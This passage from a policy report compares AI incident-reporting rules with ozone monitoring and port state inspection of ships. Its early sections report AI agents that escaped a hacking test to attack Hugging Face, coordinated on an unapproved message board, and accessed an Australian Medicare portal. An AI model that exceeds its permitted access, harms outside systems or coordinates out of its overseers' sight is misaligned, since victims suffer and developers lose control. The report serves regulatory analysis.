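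Under a broad duty to report near misses, developers could send a unit of 36 people more reports than it can review. Aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle, which encourages reporting, but they have far more investigators. A small AI regulator might do better to require immediate reports for a short list of events, such as the theft of model weights, and quarterly counts for the rest.

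### Hugging Face: the victim knew first

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Fortune's coverage of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
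| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| By the end of July | OpenAI publicly confirms its models' role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their findings |

The public learned of the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A rule that relied only on the developer would have produced no report during those four days, even if the company was completely honest. Sidhu and colleagues cite evidence of a broader pattern. In a study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were not specifically safety failures, so the share for dangerous behaviour by agents could be quite different.

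It is doubtful that the reporting duties in New York, the EU code and California all applied to the attack. If they had applied from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August. But New York's law does not take effect until 2027. Under California's law, the remaining trigger is deception of the developer, since the attack caused no known death or injury and the known damage was far below $1 billion. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could argue that this was not deception aimed at its own controls, or that it did not materially raise catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never see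 its reasoning.

The EU's position is also open to dispute. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading makes sense as policy, because otherwise the Act would not cover a model that escaped during testing, but the courts may have to decide.

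According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If he is right, the reporting duty had failed by that point. But a confidential report may have reached the AI Office without any member of parliament hearing of it. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer reported at all. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the date and type of each report they receive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, includes a similar test of whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024.

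### Medicare: at least nine weeks

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in September, at least nine weeks and possibly more than three months after it happened.

Much of that delay would have broken no deadline, even under the strictest of the three regimes. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, New York's from when the developer has good reason to believe one occurred, and the EU code's from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would not have helped Australia in July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. Requiring developers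 to review their agents' outside connections every week might have helped, and officials could check the records to see whether the reviews took place.

None of the three regimes also names Australia as a recipient of reports. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, to the federal government and to state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York may choose to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. Australia, a rich country with capable agencies, depended on a foreign company to tell it about an intrusion into one of its public services. A duty to notify the affected state directly would add almost no work for the regulator, and would help poorer market states even more.

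Public databases are a weak substitute for developers' own reports. The AI Incident Database collects press reports and public submissions, so it will not include an intrusion that neither the developer nor the victim has made public. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Schwab and colleagues, but the rise could reflect more incidents, more reporting or both.

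### CFC-11: what an independent measurement adds

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how much a source independent of the reporting party can reveal. The treaty required states to end production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once widely used to make insulating foam, by 2010. States report their production each year, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

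Scientists can estimate global emissions without those reports. The gas breaks down slowly and at a fairly well-known rate, so they can add the amount that breaks down each year to the change in the amount in the air. In round numbers, if 100,000 tonnes break down in a year and the total in the air falls by 50,000, emissions must be 50,000. If the total falls by only 35,000, emissions must be 65,000.

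Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had declined more slowly after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent. They suspected new, unreported production because old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise.

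Measurements from remote sites revealed the breach but could not identify the source. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the yearly increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of much of the rest remained unknown, partly because many regions had no stations close enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had named companies in its report that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

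China stepped up its inspections. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes by 2019, roughly to their 2008–2012 level. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though atmospheric data alone cannot prove why producers stopped. The process was also slow, since scientists published their first finding more than five years after emissions began to rise.

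The method worked despite weak local enforcement because neither the stations nor the calculation required China's permission. AI has no equivalent yet, because a skipped safety test emits nothing that outsiders can measure, although monitoring chips and data centres might one day reveal large undeclared training runs. For incidents, the closest substitute is the records of the companies and agencies that a model affects. In July, the first public sign of the attack came from Hugging Face's records, but a less watchful victim might have missed it.

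### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no outside instrument would detect, such as a skipped test or a manager's decision not to report. The chance that someone speaks up grows with the number who know. If each person who knows of a breach has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent with five people and about 88 percent with twenty. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but in practice firing one person can silence a whole team.

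California's law tries to reduce that fear. It bars developers from retaliating against protected employees or using contracts to silence them. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures with directors at least quarterly.

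However, this protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes outside contractors and an engineer elsewhere in the company who sees a falsified test. Other employees keep California's general whistleblower protection, which predates the AI law. The new protection covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee in San Francisco who wrote to a regulator in Canberra or Nairobi could not rely on it. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

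According to 高, the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, alongside complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on others' models. The confidential channel gives the Office a source that does not depend on what management chooses to report. Staff still have to follow up each tip, and a small unit may struggle to tell a serious warning from a workplace grievance, especially if the sender is anonymous and cannot attach documents without being identified.

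Whistleblowing is also limited to what people inside the company know. If nobody at OpenAI knew of the Medicare access before August, no whistleblower could have warned Australia in July, even through a perfectly protected channel.

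## How does port inspection make up for weak flag states?

Port states can inspect and detain foreign ships without waiting for an owner to report a fault. Fourteen European countries began coordinating these inspections in 1982 because many flag states were not controlling their own ships.

### What a flag state has to do

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state, even a landlocked one, register ships. Under Articles 91 and 92 (reproduced in IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions*), a ship has the nationality of its flag state and normally falls under that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. A Danish patrol that meets a foreign freighter there can therefore do very little if the freighter's lifeboats are unsafe.

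Article 94 attaches duties to this privilege. According to *Extract from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982*, the flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. It must keep a register, apply its own law to the master and crew, and ensure safety at sea, including the ship's construction, seaworthiness and crew training. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. If a flag state neglects these duties, Article 94 gives other states little recourse beyond reporting the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate the matter itself.

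Open registries made neglect more likely. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection with the country, and more than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet now sails under such flags. Registries earn fees from ships, and owners can move to a laxer registry, so a strict one risks losing income. A ship can also trade for years without visiting its flag state, which then has to send surveyors abroad or rely on recognised organisations, the private bodies that certify ships on its behalf. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) notes that neither international law nor practice has defined the term.

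Some open registries perform well. Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama together accounted for more than a third of the inspections in the European scheme in 2023–2025, and all three are on its list of better-performing flags. The problems come from a small group of registries, and not always because they lack staff. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* argues that some flag states are now unwilling, rather than unable, to control their ships.

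### Why fourteen countries acted together

*Flag States*, a chapter on the law of the sea, links the rise of port inspection to flag states' failure to exercise effective control over their ships. But if only Dutch ports detained unsafe ships, the owners could unload in Belgium, and the Netherlands would lose trade without making the North Sea any safer.

In 1978, several maritime authorities signed a more limited agreement in The Hague. Fourteen authorities signed its successor, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), in January 1982. Under its preamble, flag states still have the main responsibility, but port states must act to keep substandard ships from operating and should avoid distorting competition between ports. The founders included Greece and Norway, which had large fleets and so were exposing their own shipowners to foreign inspectors.

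The scheme now has 27 active members, covering most of coastal Europe and Canada, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. A new member must have ratified the relevant conventions and show that it employs enough qualified inspectors. Ships flying its flag must not have been detained at an above-average rate in any of the previous three years. The Paris MoU therefore deals with unequal capacity among port states partly by keeping the weakest ones out. Countries elsewhere have set up their own regional schemes.

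### One inspection, step by step

The procedure below follows the 2018 text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019). Members have amended the memorandum five times since then, so some details may have changed.

An inspection starts with a database that recalculates every ship's risk profile daily. A ship collects points as follows, and one with five or more is high-risk.

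| Feature of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil tanker, chemical tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 2, or 1 in the mildest band |
| Recognised organisation with a poor record | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

To count as low-risk, a ship needs a good record on every measure, including no detentions and no more than five faults at any inspection in the past 36 months. Its flag state must be on the white list and have undergone an audit by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. All other ships are standard-risk.

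A ship's risk profile determines when its next inspection is due. Ports may inspect a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection anywhere in the region, and must do so after six. For standard-risk ships the figures are 10 and 12 months, and for low-risk ships 24 and 36. Some events override the timetable. A collision on the way into port makes an inspection compulsory, and a crew member's complaint allows an early one.

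Inspectors must be qualified professionals, typically former ship's officers or marine engineers, with at least a year of practical inspection work. They must not have a commercial interest in the port or the ship, or work for the organisations that certify ships.

The inspector first examines the ship's certificates and forms a general impression of its condition. Valid certificates are initial evidence that the ship meets the conventions, so the inspection can end there if the ship is well kept. The inspector looks in more detail if there are "clear grounds" to believe that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls short of a convention, for example if a fire door is corroded despite a valid fire-safety certificate. The older text published by the Slovenian legal service Tax-Fin-Lex contains the same rule. Some ships get a fuller examination even without such grounds. Under Britain's version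 of the rules, *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), these include high-risk ships, and tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old.

Port inspectors need to check more than paperwork. In the autumn of 2025, they paid special attention to ballast water systems, which keep ships from carrying invasive species between seas. Paris MoU (2026) reported that plans and certificates were generally in order, but that often the equipment did not work properly or the crew did not know how to use it.

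The inspector records each fault as a deficiency and gives the master a written report. Most deficiencies are minor enough for the ship to sail, sometimes on condition that the crew fixes them at the next port. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port state detains the ship until the hazard is gone. It does not detain a ship for accidental damage if the owner reported the damage promptly and is repairing it.

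After detaining a ship, the port state must immediately notify the flag state in writing, along with any recognised organisation that issued the ship's certificates. The owner pays for the inspection, and the ship cannot leave until the port state has received payment or a guarantee. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal. If the port lacks the facilities for a repair, the port state may let the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard.

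Repeated detentions lead to a ban, which the memorandum calls refusal of access. A ship with a black-listed flag is banned after its third detention in 36 months, and a ship with a grey-listed flag after its third in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second twelve. A third lasts at least two years, and becomes permanent unless the ship has by then moved to a white-listed flag and a company with a good record. Ports can also ban a ship that leaves during a detention or doesn't arrive at the repair yard. Of the 45 bans in 2023–2025, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for not arriving at the repair yard, and one for leaving during a detention.

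### One database and a shared workload

Member states record their inspection results and port calls in THETIS, a shared database hosted by the European Maritime Safety Agency, an EU body. An inspector in Spain can see that Greece examined a ship last month and inspect a different one instead. If Italy detains a ship that later sails to Canada, Canadian inspectors can see the detention.

The scheme publishes the name of each detained ship, its operating company, the reasons for the detention and, for many bulk cargoes, the firm that chartered the ship. So a charterer with a reputation to protect can look up a ship before hiring it.

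Members also divide the work through a "fair share" mechanism, which Council of the European Union documents describe as allocating each country a number of inspections a year. Every country must inspect overdue ships and may inspect those that have merely become eligible. The Council documents acknowledge that these optional inspections become compulsory in practice for a country with few overdue ships. If a country's share is 500 inspections and only 380 overdue ships arrive, its inspectors must also examine 120 ships that they could otherwise have let pass. The quota makes it harder for a government to attract traffic by quietly inspecting less, although the number of inspections is a poor measure of how thorough they were.

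Under the memorandum, ships of non-parties receive "no more favourable treatment", so a flag state cannot exempt its ships by refusing to join a convention. When the port state has joined a convention and the flag state has not, the ship has no certificate under that convention, so the inspector goes straight to a more detailed inspection. The ship must then reach a comparable level of safety or accept restrictions.

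### How many detentions put a flag on the black list?

Each year the Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, using the inspections of the past three years. Comparing raw detention rates would be unfair to small registries, because two detentions in five inspections could easily be bad luck. The scheme leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. For the others, Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a formula for the number of detentions above which a flag goes on the black list:

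limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the detention rate that the members tolerate, which they have set at 7 percent. Np is the expected number of detentions at that rate. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from Np by chance. With z = 1.645, a flag whose true rate was exactly 7 percent would exceed the limit about 5 percent of the time. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers.

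Ports inspected ships under Cameroon's flag 138 times in 2023–2025. At a detention rate of 7 percent, the expected number of detentions is 138 × 0.07 = 9.66. The standard deviation is √(9.66 × 0.93), or about 3.00, and 1.645 times that is 4.93. The limit is 9.66 + 0.5 + 4.93 = 15.09, or about 15. Ports detained Cameroonian ships 44 times, in almost a third of the inspections.

Inspectors in Asia and the Pacific reached a similar result. The Tokyo MoU, the region's equivalent scheme, detained Cameroonian ships 52 times in 218 inspections over the same three years, against a limit of 22, according to its *Flag Performance List*. European inspectors were therefore probably not just being harsh on Cameroon.

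For the white list, the scheme subtracts the last two terms instead of adding them. With 138 inspections, that gives a limit of about 4 detentions. Flags between the two limits go on the grey list.

The annual report understates how bad black-listed flags are by describing them as significantly worse than average. The average detention rate over the three years was about 4 percent, so a flag has to do much worse than average just to reach the 7 percent yardstick. Panama is on the white list even though its rate of 5.9 percent (338 detentions in 5,731 inspections) is above average. A flag's listing also depends on how many inspections its ships have had. Tunisia, with 5 detentions in 31 inspections (16 percent), is on the grey list, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, with 42 in 372 (11 percent), is on the black list, because a high rate is less likely to be due to chance over 372 inspections.

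The scheme will change its method on 6 July 2027. Under the rules in Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, recognised organisations will then fall into the lowest group if their detention rate is at least twice the overall average, and into the highest only if their rate is below the average. The document describes this change as consistent with the one for flags. If the same thresholds apply to flags, Panama would drop out of the top group on its present record.

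### The excess factor and its consequences

The Paris MoU calculates an excess factor to show how far a flag is beyond its black-list limit. A flag exactly at the limit scores 1. The scheme then raises the tolerated rate by 3 percentage points at a time, recalculates the limit, and adds a point for each new limit the flag reaches.

Cameroon's 44 detentions exceed the limit of about 43.4 that applies when the tolerated rate is raised six steps to 25 percent, but not the limit of about 47.8 at 28 percent. Its total is about 14 percent of the way from the lower limit to the higher one, so its excess factor is 7.14, the worst of any flag. An excess factor between 1 and 2 means medium risk, and anything above 4 means very high risk. The Comoros and Tanzania are the only other flags in the very high band.

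These scores count toward the risk profiles of individual ships. A 15-year-old bulk carrier has two points for its type and one for its age. If it has a clean record and flies a white-listed flag, it stays at three points and is at worst a standard-risk ship, which ports have to inspect once a year. The same ship under Cameroon's flag gets two more points and becomes a high-risk ship, which ports have to inspect every six months. The owner of a sound ship therefore faces more frequent inspections because of the registry's bad record, and has a reason to choose a better registry.

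Port inspection can also lead registries to make ships look for faults before a foreign inspector does. Belize's registry, IMMARBE, requires ships that are due for inspection to complete a self-inspection checklist 15 days before reaching a Paris MoU port, according to an agent's notice. The stated aim is to improve Belize's position on the Paris MoU's lists, though Belize is still on the black list.

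This feedback also makes detention rates harder to interpret. Ports inspect ships from black-listed flags more often and more thoroughly, and thorough inspections find more defects. The extra scrutiny may explain part of a bad flag's detention rate, though it could hardly account for a rate eight times the average.

### What inspectors found in 2025

In 2025, members carried out 16,474 inspections on about 14,550 ships. They found at least one deficiency in 60 percent of inspections and detained the ship in 688 of them, or 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024. They banned 19 ships, up from 15 the year before.

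Detention rates varied widely by type of ship and even more by flag. Inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 percent. The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5 percent of inspections in 2023–2025 but about 20 percent of detentions.

Inspectors visit risky ships more often, which raises the 4.18 percent rate relative to the true share of unsafe ships, but they also miss some faults, which lowers it. The rate is therefore not an estimate of that share. A rising rate can reflect worse ships, better targeting or stricter inspectors. The Paris MoU is treating the increase as a possible sign of declining standards, but found no particular type of fault that explained it.

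### Why the method works

Port inspection depends on the ship coming to port. A freighter earns money by delivering cargo, so it eventually has to dock, and the port state can then board it without the flag state's help. Ships that only pass along the coast escape inspection, and the Paris MoU regards them as a growing problem.

Most of the defects are also visible. In 2025, inspectors recorded 1,609 problems with fire doors and similar openings, 654 dirty engine rooms and 646 faulty electrical installations. An experienced officer can find such defects in an ordinary visit, show them to the master, and return to check whether the crew has fixed them. The flag state can dispute whether a defect was serious enough to detain the ship, but it can hardly deny that the defect exists.

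Countries can use each other's inspection results in their risk profiles because their inspectors apply a shared standard. The 2018 text lists 17 conventions and protocols, and Portuguese and Polish inspectors apply the same set, as far as their countries have ratified them. Many flag states have accepted these conventions too, so they cannot easily dismiss a detention as a foreign government's preference. California and the EU cannot yet exchange findings this way because their AI rules define serious incidents differently.

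Finally, detention costs the owner money. Suppose a ship earns $12,000 a day and needs $50,000 of repairs. If the owner postpones them and a port detains the ship for ten days, the owner still pays the $50,000 and also loses $120,000 in earnings, not counting the cost of the inspection. The port state can impose this loss just by keeping the ship at the quay, without winning a court case or collecting a fine from a company on another continent. This gives the owner a strong reason to finish the repairs quickly.

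## How well does port inspection work, and where does it fail?

Swedish records suggest that many owners respond to port inspection by repairing their ships. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, ships had 63 percent fewer deficiencies than at the previous inspection.

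### Do inspections make ships safer?

Inspections may not have caused the whole fall. Suppose a ship has four visible faults on average, but the number varies from none to ten from day to day. If a port recalls the ship early because inspectors found ten, they will probably find fewer next time even if the owner has repaired nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. The worst ships may also have dropped out of the comparison, because an owner who does not want to pay for repairs can scrap the ship or stop sending it to Sweden. And an inspector who has the previous report may check the old faults and look less carefully for new ones.

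A general improvement in shipping is a less likely explanation. A companion study of the same Swedish inspections, *An econometric analysis of deficiencies noted in port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2007), found that a ship's age, type and flag largely determined how many faults inspectors reported, while the year of inspection made no significant difference. Inspections therefore probably caused part of the fall, but 63 percent likely overstates their effect.

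Fewer faults do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, combined data on 183,000 port inspections and 11,000 accidents. She could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents (those that destroy a ship, kill someone or cause severe pollution), but not on the probability of serious or less serious ones.

This is more encouraging than it sounds, because inspectors detain ships mainly for hazards that could cause the worst accidents, which matter most. Many smaller accidents, such as a knock against the quay, come from mistakes that checking equipment would not prevent. Targeting riskier ships also makes any effect harder to detect, because inspected ships could have more accidents than others even if every inspection made a ship safer.

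The inspection schemes themselves sometimes claim more. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* says that a falling casualty rate, which correlates strongly with the detention rate, has proved the Asia-Pacific scheme's success. But better-built ships would lower both rates without any help from inspectors, and detention rates can also fall because inspectors do less. According to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, the lowest detention rate of the past eleven years was 2.31 percent, in 2021. Ships probably weren't at their safest in that pandemic year, but inspectors reached 57 percent of those visiting the region, compared with about 70 percent before.

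### Same rules, different inspectors

Port states differ in how strictly they inspect, even in Europe, where EU law makes the Paris MoU's procedures binding. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) compared 32,206 inspections by 25 European states in 2014 and 2015. One state found at least one fault in 69 percent of its inspections, and another in only 20 percent. Detention rates ranged from zero, in two states, to 11.8 percent.

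Some ports receive worse ships, so the researchers adjusted for each ship's type, age and flag, and for the type of inspection. Even after these adjustments, states differed widely. In five states, the chance of finding any fault was more than 40 percentage points lower than in the state they used as a benchmark. Adjusted detention rates differed by about 11 percentage points between the most and least severe states, although the average detention rate was only 3.4 percent.

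These adjusted figures could be too high or too low. Ships of the same age, type and flag can differ greatly in maintenance, so some states may still have received worse ships. But lenient inspectors are also less likely to see grounds for a more detailed inspection, so comparing only detailed inspections removed some of the leniency the researchers were trying to measure. The ships still mattered more than the country. The country alone explained 6.5 percent of the variation in whether inspectors found a fault, and adding the ships' characteristics raised this to 22.1 percent.

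A state can also record many faults but detain few ships. One of the 25 states averaged 3.5 faults per inspection, among the highest figures, but had the lowest adjusted detention rate. An owner would probably prefer its ports to those of a state that recorded fewer faults but detained more ships. The study does not name the states because the data identified individual inspectors, so the public cannot tell which governments are lenient.

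Staffing may explain part of the difference. The states employed between 2 and 120 inspectors each, and each state decides how many to send aboard. Inspectors working alone carried out 57 percent of the inspections and detained the ship in 1.7 percent of them. Pairs detained the ship in 4.3 percent of their inspections, and teams of three or more in 13.8 percent. A larger team can examine the bridge and the engine room more thoroughly in the same time. But Graziano and colleagues warn that the causation may be reversed, since authorities may send more inspectors to ships they already suspect. Ship characteristics do not account for the gap between lone inspectors and teams of three or more, which was 14 percentage points after adjusting for them.

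Inspectors' professional backgrounds mattered less. Naval architects and engineers were about 1 percentage point more likely to take part in a detention than former deck officers, and former ships' engineers about half a point more likely. Hiring a different mix of professionals would therefore do little to close 11-point gaps between states.

Europe should have the fewest of these differences, because it has the oldest scheme, binding law, and shared training and software. Graziano, Schröder-Hinrichs and Olçer (2017), in *After 40 years of regional and coordinated ship safety inspections*, therefore chose it as a critical case, since inconsistencies there probably exist elsewhere too. They interviewed 14 experts and traced the discrepancies to both individual inspectors and national conditions. Officials were more critical of the scheme's consistency than most representatives of industry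 and seafarers, possibly because officials had access to unpublished data.

### What a detention rate measures

The three regional schemes below reported very different detention rates in 2025. The figures come from the Paris and Tokyo annual reports and from the Black Sea MoU's *Port State Control in the Black Sea Region*.

| Region | Inspections, 2025 | Detentions, 2025 | Detention rate, 2025 | Detention rate, 2021 |
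|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% | 3.49% |
| Tokyo | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% | 2.31% |
| Black Sea | 5,117 | 347 | 6.78% | 3.17% |

A detention rate combines the quality of the ships with the strictness of the inspectors. If inspectors never detain a sound ship, then:

detention rate = share of inspected ships that deserve detention × share of those ships that inspectors detain

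If 10 percent of the ships in one region deserve detention and inspectors detain 40 percent of them, the detention rate is 4 percent. If only 5 percent deserve detention in another region but inspectors detain 80 percent of them, the rate is also 4 percent. The second region has safer ships and better inspectors, but the detention rate alone doesn't show either difference.

Both factors seem to matter in the Black Sea. Ships there are often old and fly flags with poor inspection records. Ships more than 35 years old made up 18 percent of inspections. Ships flagged to Palau and to Saint Kitts and Nevis, both on the Paris black list, accounted for about 12 percent, compared with 2 percent in the Paris region. But port states also differed widely in how often they detained ships. Türkiye detained ships in 22.13 percent of inspections and Georgia in 1.90 percent, while Ukraine detained none in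 1,560 inspections. Ukraine is at war and has good reason not to hold merchant ships in ports that may come under attack. Without its inspections, the regional detention rate would be 9.8 percent.

The Tokyo scheme publishes the risk profiles of the ships each member inspects, so port states that receive similar ships can be compared. All percentages except the detention rates are calculated from its published counts.

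| Port state, 2025 | Inspections | High-risk ships | Inspections that found a fault | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,894 | 49% | 95% | 6.96% |
| Viet Nam | 3,076 | 44% | 40% | 0.10% |
| Chile | 767 | 21% | 69% | 1.17% |
| Peru | 1,554 | 20% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Singapore | 528 | 88% | 88% | 8.52% |

Singapore has the highest detention rate in the table, but it concentrates on high-risk ships, so its inspectors are not necessarily the strictest. China's detention rate was about 70 times Viet Nam's, which is harder to explain because the two inspected nearly the same proportion of high-risk ships. At China's rate, Viet Nam would have detained about 214 ships instead of three.

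Peru and Chile are neighbours, and the ships they inspected had almost identical risk profiles, but Chilean inspectors found faults in 69 percent of inspections and Peruvian inspectors in fewer than 5 percent. Differences in reporting may explain some of this gap, and risk categories are crude, but it is hard to believe that the ships visiting Peru were so much better maintained. Peru also inspected 63 percent of the ships that visited it, the highest share of any member, and would rank near the top of a scheme that judged its members by the number of inspections.

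Uneven strictness also distorts flag states' records. At the 2025 rates, a registry whose ships underwent 1,000 inspections would collect about 70 detentions if all the inspections were in China and one if all were in Viet Nam. Knapp concluded from her older data that regional differences in detention came mainly from the port states and how they treated deficiencies, and not necessarily from the ships' age, size, flag or owner. She recommended using other information as well to target ships, such as recent changes of owner, which the Paris points system does not count.

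### How ships avoid inspection

Owners can exploit these differences by choosing lenient ports, which researchers call port-shopping. It works best when the cargo can go to several ports, as with a container that could enter Europe through any of a dozen harbours. Shared databases limit the benefit within a region, because a ship that skips one strict port is still due for inspection at the next. Records are harder to share between regions. The Asia-Pacific database in Moscow has links to several other schemes, but its link to the Paris database is currently suspended. Inspectors can still look up a ship in the published results.

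Some owners ignore detentions. The Black Sea MoU has set up a working group to strengthen procedures for ships that leave while detained and for ships allowed to sail to a repair yard.

Changing flag is another way to escape a bad record, at least for a while, because a list based on three years of inspections is slow to reflect a registry's recent intake of bad ships. Gambia's ships had 56 inspections in the Asia-Pacific region in 2023–2025, 53 of them in 2025. Inspectors detained the ship in 17 of the 2025 inspections, or 32 percent, the highest rate of any flag with at least 20 inspections. But Paris MoU ports inspected Gambian ships only eight times in 2025, and Gambia stayed below the 30 inspections over three years that a flag needs to appear on the European lists. A ship that moved to Gambia's flag could not qualify as low-risk in Europe, but it avoided the extra risk points that come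 with a black-listed flag.

Other ships claim a nationality that no state has given them. In May 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) announced that Sint Maarten has no international ship registry, yet Asia-Pacific ports inspected ships flying its flag 32 times that year. Tokyo MOU treats those registrations as fraudulent, along with others under the flags of Aruba and Malawi, and excludes them from its flag lists. The port can still detain such a ship, but no flag state supervises the repairs or has the detention counted against its record.

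According to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, the agency's database marks a fraudulently registered ship with a "false flag" until it has a new registration. IMO members agreed in March 2025 to start work on guidelines. *IMO wonders how to start its fight against flagging fraud* (Bush, 2025) reported that progress was slow and that states were split over how to proceed.

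Sanctions have made evasion more profitable. The shadow fleet consists largely of tankers that carry sanctioned oil and conceal who owns them. Baird Maritime's *Strengthening the link between ship and state* argues that sanctioned traders have an obvious reason to use lax registries. Their tankers can load in an exporting country and unload in one that wants the oil, without entering a port that would detain them.

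### Unable or unwilling?

With the dark fleet growing, Eduardo Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argued in his 2025 article *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* that some flag states are unwilling rather than unable to control their ships. He thinks legal debate should move on from the older worry that open registries could not control ships whose owners lived far away.

A flag state needs skilled surveyors to find a cracked hull, but not to turn away a tanker that another registry has just expelled. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* finds that many registries accept ships after minimal checks and do not verify who really owns them. Shadow fleet vessels can then change flags as enforcement approaches, and no binding international rules on registration prevent this.

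The argument does not fit every case. Sint Maarten never registered the ships that fly its flag, so it is not an unwilling flag state. A poor government may also be unable to control the private company that runs its registry, even if it wants to. But a state that knowingly sells its flag to sanctioned tankers needs a reason to stop, such as the threat of losing other business. Port inspection creates that threat only if the registry's other customers use ports that inspect strictly.

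### When the catch moves to another port

Regular port inspection has largely left out fishing vessels. The Paris MoU plans to explore whether it could inspect them, while the Tokyo scheme already encourages its members to do so and keeps a separate database of the results. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the main treaty on the subject, the Port State Measures Agreement, in 2009, and it took effect in 2016. The treaty requires foreign fishing vessels to ask permission before entering a member's port and to give details of their catch. If the port state has sufficient proof that a vessel fished illegally, it must keep the vessel out or admit it only for inspection and similar action. If the port state finds that a vessel already in port broke the rules, the vessel cannot land its fish or refuel there.

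The treaty does not bind port states that have not joined. Suppose a vessel carries $500,000 worth of illegally caught tuna and a member's port refuses it entry. The owner spends an extra $30,000 on fuel and wages, only 6 percent of the catch's value, to send it to a port outside the treaty, and still sells the tuna for $500,000.

A buyer can still pack the tuna into a container at the lax port and ship it to the strict state that refused the fishing vessel. The agreement generally exempts container ships that carry only fish already landed elsewhere, unless there are clear grounds to suspect them of supporting illegal fishing. To stop such shipments, the strict state would have to check where imported fish was caught, which requires trustworthy catch records from the flag state or the lax port.

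Port inspection works only on owners who need to use the inspecting ports, and only if inspectors in all those ports apply the same standard. Persuading more states to join would make inspection harder to avoid, but only if the new members inspected properly. If two neighbouring members differed as much in checking fishing vessels as Peru and Chile did in checking merchant ships, owners could land illegal catches in the more lenient country without leaving the treaty area.

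## What happens when one state's regulator leads for all the others?

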